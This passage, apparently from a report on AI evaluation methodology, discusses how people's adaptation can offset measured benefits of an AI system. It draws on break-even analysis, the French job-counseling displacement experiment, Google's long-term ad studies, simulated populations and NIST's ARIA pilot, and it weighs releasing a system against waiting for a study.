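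The break-even value is often more useful than a point forecast. If one analyst forecast 900 wrongful demands and another 1,100, they would disagree about whether the system reduces harm, even though they expect the company to behave in almost the same way. The break-even value does not depend on either forecast, and it shows what to monitor after release. The company already counts its letters and could audit a sample for errors each month, so a regulator could make its approval lapse if the estimated number of wrongful demands exceeds the break-even value.

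Sometimes the break-even value makes it unnecessary to forecast the number of letters. If the AI had cut the error rate to 0.1 percent, the company would have to send a million letters a month to cause as many wrongful demands as before. If it owned only 150,000 debts and sent at most one letter a month for each, it could not send that many.

A break-even value is only as reliable as the test it is calculated from. If the 0.8 percent came from 20 errors in 2,500 letters, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.2 percent, and the break-even value from about 4 down to 1.6. To estimate how likely people are to reach the break-even value, an evaluator also needs measurements of how they respond.

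### Varying the share of people treated

To find out whether one person's gain is another's loss, researchers can vary the share of people in each market who get a program. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) did this in 235 local job markets in France in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* They sorted the markets into groups of five similar ones and, within each group, randomly assigned one market to offer intensive job counseling to none of its eligible job seekers, and the others to offer it to a quarter, half, three quarters or all of them. They then randomly chose which eligible job seekers in each market would get the offer. Those eligible were under 30, had at least two years of college and had struggled to find steady work for six months or more. Private agencies provided the counseling and earned most of their fee only if a client found a lasting job and kept it.

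Among people who had no job at the start, those offered counseling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work after eight months than those in the same market who were not offered it. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have long-term work than job seekers in markets with no counseling program. Compared with having no program at all, the offer therefore raised a person's chances by only about 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An ordinary trial inside one market would have measured 2.5 points, so the offset share is 0.84. Even this figure leaves out the loss to people who were not offered counseling.

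According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized evaluations, the gains disappeared within twelve months. In extremely competitive job markets, people who were not offered the program were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have work than people in markets without it.

Even with an experiment this large, Crépon and colleagues could not tell whether displacement of other job seekers grew as the program expanded. Only 35 percent of those offered counseling enrolled, and eligible graduates made up, on average, only 19 percent of the young people looking for similar work. The share of these young job seekers who were offered counseling was therefore only 9.5 points higher in markets where three quarters of eligible graduates got the offer than in markets where a quarter did. The researchers also had no data on ineligible job seekers, who may have lost jobs as well.

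The design is expensive. The researchers selected nearly 30,000 people for surveys and followed them for up to 20 months. Other policies can also disrupt such a long experiment. In July 2008, the French government offered the agencies a more profitable counseling contract. The agencies almost stopped work on the experiment, so the researchers left out the last three monthly groups.

A developer could use this design for the apartment application tool by offering it to a different share of applicants in each city. Adding users in the same few cities would improve precision only a little, because precision would depend heavily on the number of cities. The design would not work for a tool used by freelancers who compete worldwide, because the developer could not divide them into separate markets.

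### Separating learned behavior from immediate response

Other adaptation happens within one person, as when users slowly stop checking an AI system's work. Google faced a similar problem with advertising. If it shows more ads, the number of clicks changes at once because there are more ads to click. Over the following months, people may also learn to ignore ads or to pay more attention to them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) wanted to measure this learning. But the immediate effect varied with the season and with other changes to the search page, and this variation could easily hide the learned effect. Statistical adjustments did not solve the problem.

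One solution was to run an ordinary experiment for months and then show both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned. This method gave no result until the end, so the researchers added another group that saw the changed ads for only one day. Each day, they drew new members for this group from people who normally saw the standard ads. The one-day group and the long-term group saw the same ads that day, but only the long-term group had months of experience with them. The difference in how readily the two groups clicked measured learning while the experiment was still running.

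*Focus on the Long-Term* describes experiments with ten changes to Google's ads. People's willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same rate after each change. The paper found that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked determined how they responded. The effects were strong on phones, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years. More ads might have looked better in a short test, because it would have counted the extra clicks before people learned to ignore the ads.

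An AI developer could measure how well users check an assistant's output in the same way. Suppose one group uses a new version of the assistant for three months, while a second group normally uses the old version and gets the new one for a single day. That day, the developer plants the same errors in both groups' output. If the long-term users catch 60 percent of the errors and the one-day users catch 78 percent, the 18-point gap comes from learned behavior and not from the assistant's accuracy, since both groups are using the same version.

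Each of Google's studies took about three months, so the researchers had very few results for building a model that predicts learning. The model worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ads, but responses to changes in the page's design were much harder to predict. The experiments assigned users at random, not advertisers, so the researchers could not tell from them how advertisers would react. With an AI assistant, the method would also fail if the one-day users noticed the switch and checked more carefully because the assistant was unfamiliar.

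### Groups that go without the system for years

Some responses take longer than three months. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, listeners were about three times as sensitive to advertising as a one-month test would have shown. To measure slow responses, a company can withhold a system from a randomly chosen group of people for years.

Facebook has kept 0.5 percent of its users free of ads since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that platforms keep such groups to measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period. Researchers also used Facebook's group to study the effects of ads after people had had years to get used to them. They found that people with and without ads valued Facebook about equally.

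Such a group can still be misleading about the effect on everyone, because it shows what happens to a few people who lack a system that everyone else has, not what would happen if nobody had it. For example, if applicants compete for a fixed number of jobs, those with an AI tool may be hired more often than those without it, even though the tool has created no jobs.

People kept on the older system may also switch to a rival's product, or refuse to take part, as some developers did in METR's second trial. The company has to maintain that system for them, and they miss any benefit of the new one. A small group provides little evidence about rare harms, because it may include nobody who suffers them.

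### Simulated populations

Because real people take months to respond, *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) proposes using language models to simulate each consenting employee from personnel records, psychological questionnaires and data such as calendars. A company can introduce an AI tool to its real employees for the first time only once, but it could try several ways of introducing the tool to the same simulated staff and compare how trust, engagement and use changed from day to day.

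The copies are useful only if they respond as the employees would. Vaid and Whillans propose checking whether the copies' moods and attitudes vary and change as gradually as those of real employees, and whether the copies reproduce the known effects of past changes at work. Their paper gives no results from such checks, and they present simulation as a way to choose what to pilot, not as a replacement for pilots.

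Reproducing known effects is the more relevant check for adaptation, but a language model may have read about a published study during training and could give the right answer from memory. A fairer test would be to have the simulation forecast a rollout before it begins, then compare the forecast with what employees do. Lucas's criticism of economic forecasts also applies, because the models learned from text about how people behaved before the new tool existed. Employees who agree to be copied may also trust management more than their colleagues do, so a plan that works on the copies could fail with everyone else.

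*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated organizations instead of individuals. Language models played AI developers, funders and a regulator, while fixed rules governed 51 groups of customers. The simulation tested the effect of keeping benchmark questions secret, with secret questions rewarding a slightly different mix of skills from public ones. Secrecy brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on ten of 13 benchmarks and moved them further away on three. One of the three was a medical benchmark. Its secret questions gave more credit for general reasoning, which developers had already built up because other benchmarks rewarded it.

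The developers' responses mattered for this result, since repeating the calculation with the skills developers had at the start gave the wrong direction for three benchmarks. Replacing the language models with simple rules gave the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. That makes the finding less likely to be a quirk of one model, but both versions share assumptions about scoring, so their agreement doesn't show that real developers would behave this way. Dave and colleagues describe validation as an open problem. They use the simulation to generate hypotheses and say it "predicts no real market".

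Evaluators can still use unvalidated simulations in a break-even analysis to find responses they have overlooked. For example, a simulated debt collector might start buying old debts that nobody had thought worth pursuing. The evaluator could include this response in the high case without knowing how likely it is.

### What field frameworks have measured

Researchers using FRAME, the testing method that follows panels of people, would observe real behavior instead. *Real-World AI Evaluation* describes panelists who use an AI system for realistic tasks, while scripted sessions run the same tasks without panelists. Comparing the two would show how much the results depend on what people do. Researchers would also record when panelists override the system, work around its failures or give up on it, and could repeat the study to see whether these habits change.

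These would be useful measures of how users adapt, but neither FRAME's white paper nor the project's web page, Virginia State University's *FRAME*, reports any measurements yet. The white paper leaves the exact formulas to later work. FRAME also recreates workplaces with substitute tasks to protect private data, so it would probably miss responses by competitors, customers and regulators.

NIST, the US standards agency, ran a pilot that compared tests with and without people. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organizations submitted seven AI applications for three kinds of task: discussing television shows without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. The pilot tested the applications with fixed prompts, with people trying to make them fail, and with people using them in realistic settings.

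NIST (2025) gives example scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. A meal planner scored 6.30 with fixed prompts and 2.80 with ordinary users. A trip planner scored 0.72 with fixed prompts and 2.36 with ordinary users. Fixed prompts can therefore make an application look either more or less risky than it is when ordinary people use it. These are individual examples, and NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another.

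The pilot measured how people used the applications, not how their behavior changed over time. Participants reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or use the application again, but intentions only weakly predict what people will do after months of use. To measure adaptation, NIST could bring the same people back several times and record what they had done between sessions.

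### The case for testing before release

Ordinary tests are still necessary. Every forecast of the total effect starts from a test result, even though capability tests capture only first-order effects, as Schwartz and colleagues correctly note. In the debt collection example, the break-even value came entirely from the test result. Tests are also good at ranking similar systems. If two assistants cost the same, seem equally good to users and lead people to behave in the same way, the one with half the error rate will cause half as many errors, whatever that behavior is.

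Defenders of testing can also point out that many measured offsets are partial. Seat belt laws kept most or all of their benefit, and people with more efficient vehicles drive more, but this uses up only about a third of the energy saved. These cases are good evidence against assuming that adaptation will usually cancel an improvement. The evidence is weaker where people compete for something scarce, as with French job counseling, or use something without paying, as with new highways, because the offset was nearly complete in both cases.

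Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial of a data-driven advising program at Georgia State University, which raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. If the university had kept the program from everyone until the trial ended, several classes of students would have missed the benefit.

Whether to wait for a study before deploying an AI system depends on how bad the worst case is and whether the developer can withdraw the system. Suppose a test implies that the system will prevent 100 deaths a year. There is an 80 percent chance that adaptation offsets 40 percent of this benefit, which leaves 60 deaths prevented a year, and a 20 percent chance of a backfire. Finding out which will happen requires a two-year study. The table shows the average number of deaths prevented over ten years for a mild and a severe backfire.

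| Policy | Backfire adds 50 deaths a year | Backfire adds 500 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Release now and never withdraw | 380 | −520 |
| Wait two years, then release only if it helps | 384 | 384 |
| Release now, study it, and withdraw it if it backfires | 460 | 280 |

The best policy is to release the system and measure what happens if a backfire would be mild, but to wait if it would be severe, even though the chance of a backfire is only 20 percent. If the developer cannot withdraw the system, for example because it has published the model for anyone to download, studying it after release no longer limits the damage, and only the first two policies remain.

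The table applies only if a study before release can reveal the backfire. If the harm appears only when the system is widely used, a small study won't detect it however long it runs, so waiting for one gains nothing. The developer could instead release the system fully in a few randomly chosen cities and compare them with cities that don't have it. This exposes fewer people than a full release would, while still allowing queues, prices and competition to change. It works only if the harm stays within those cities and the developer can reverse it there.

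For rare and irreversible harms, a test may not give a useful estimate of the rate of harm per use. If a system completes 3,000 test tasks without a catastrophic failure, a developer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Over ten million uses, that rate would allow up to about 10,000 failures. That evidence can't show that even a small behavioral response is safe, so the developer has to limit how widely people can use the system or how much damage a single failure can do.
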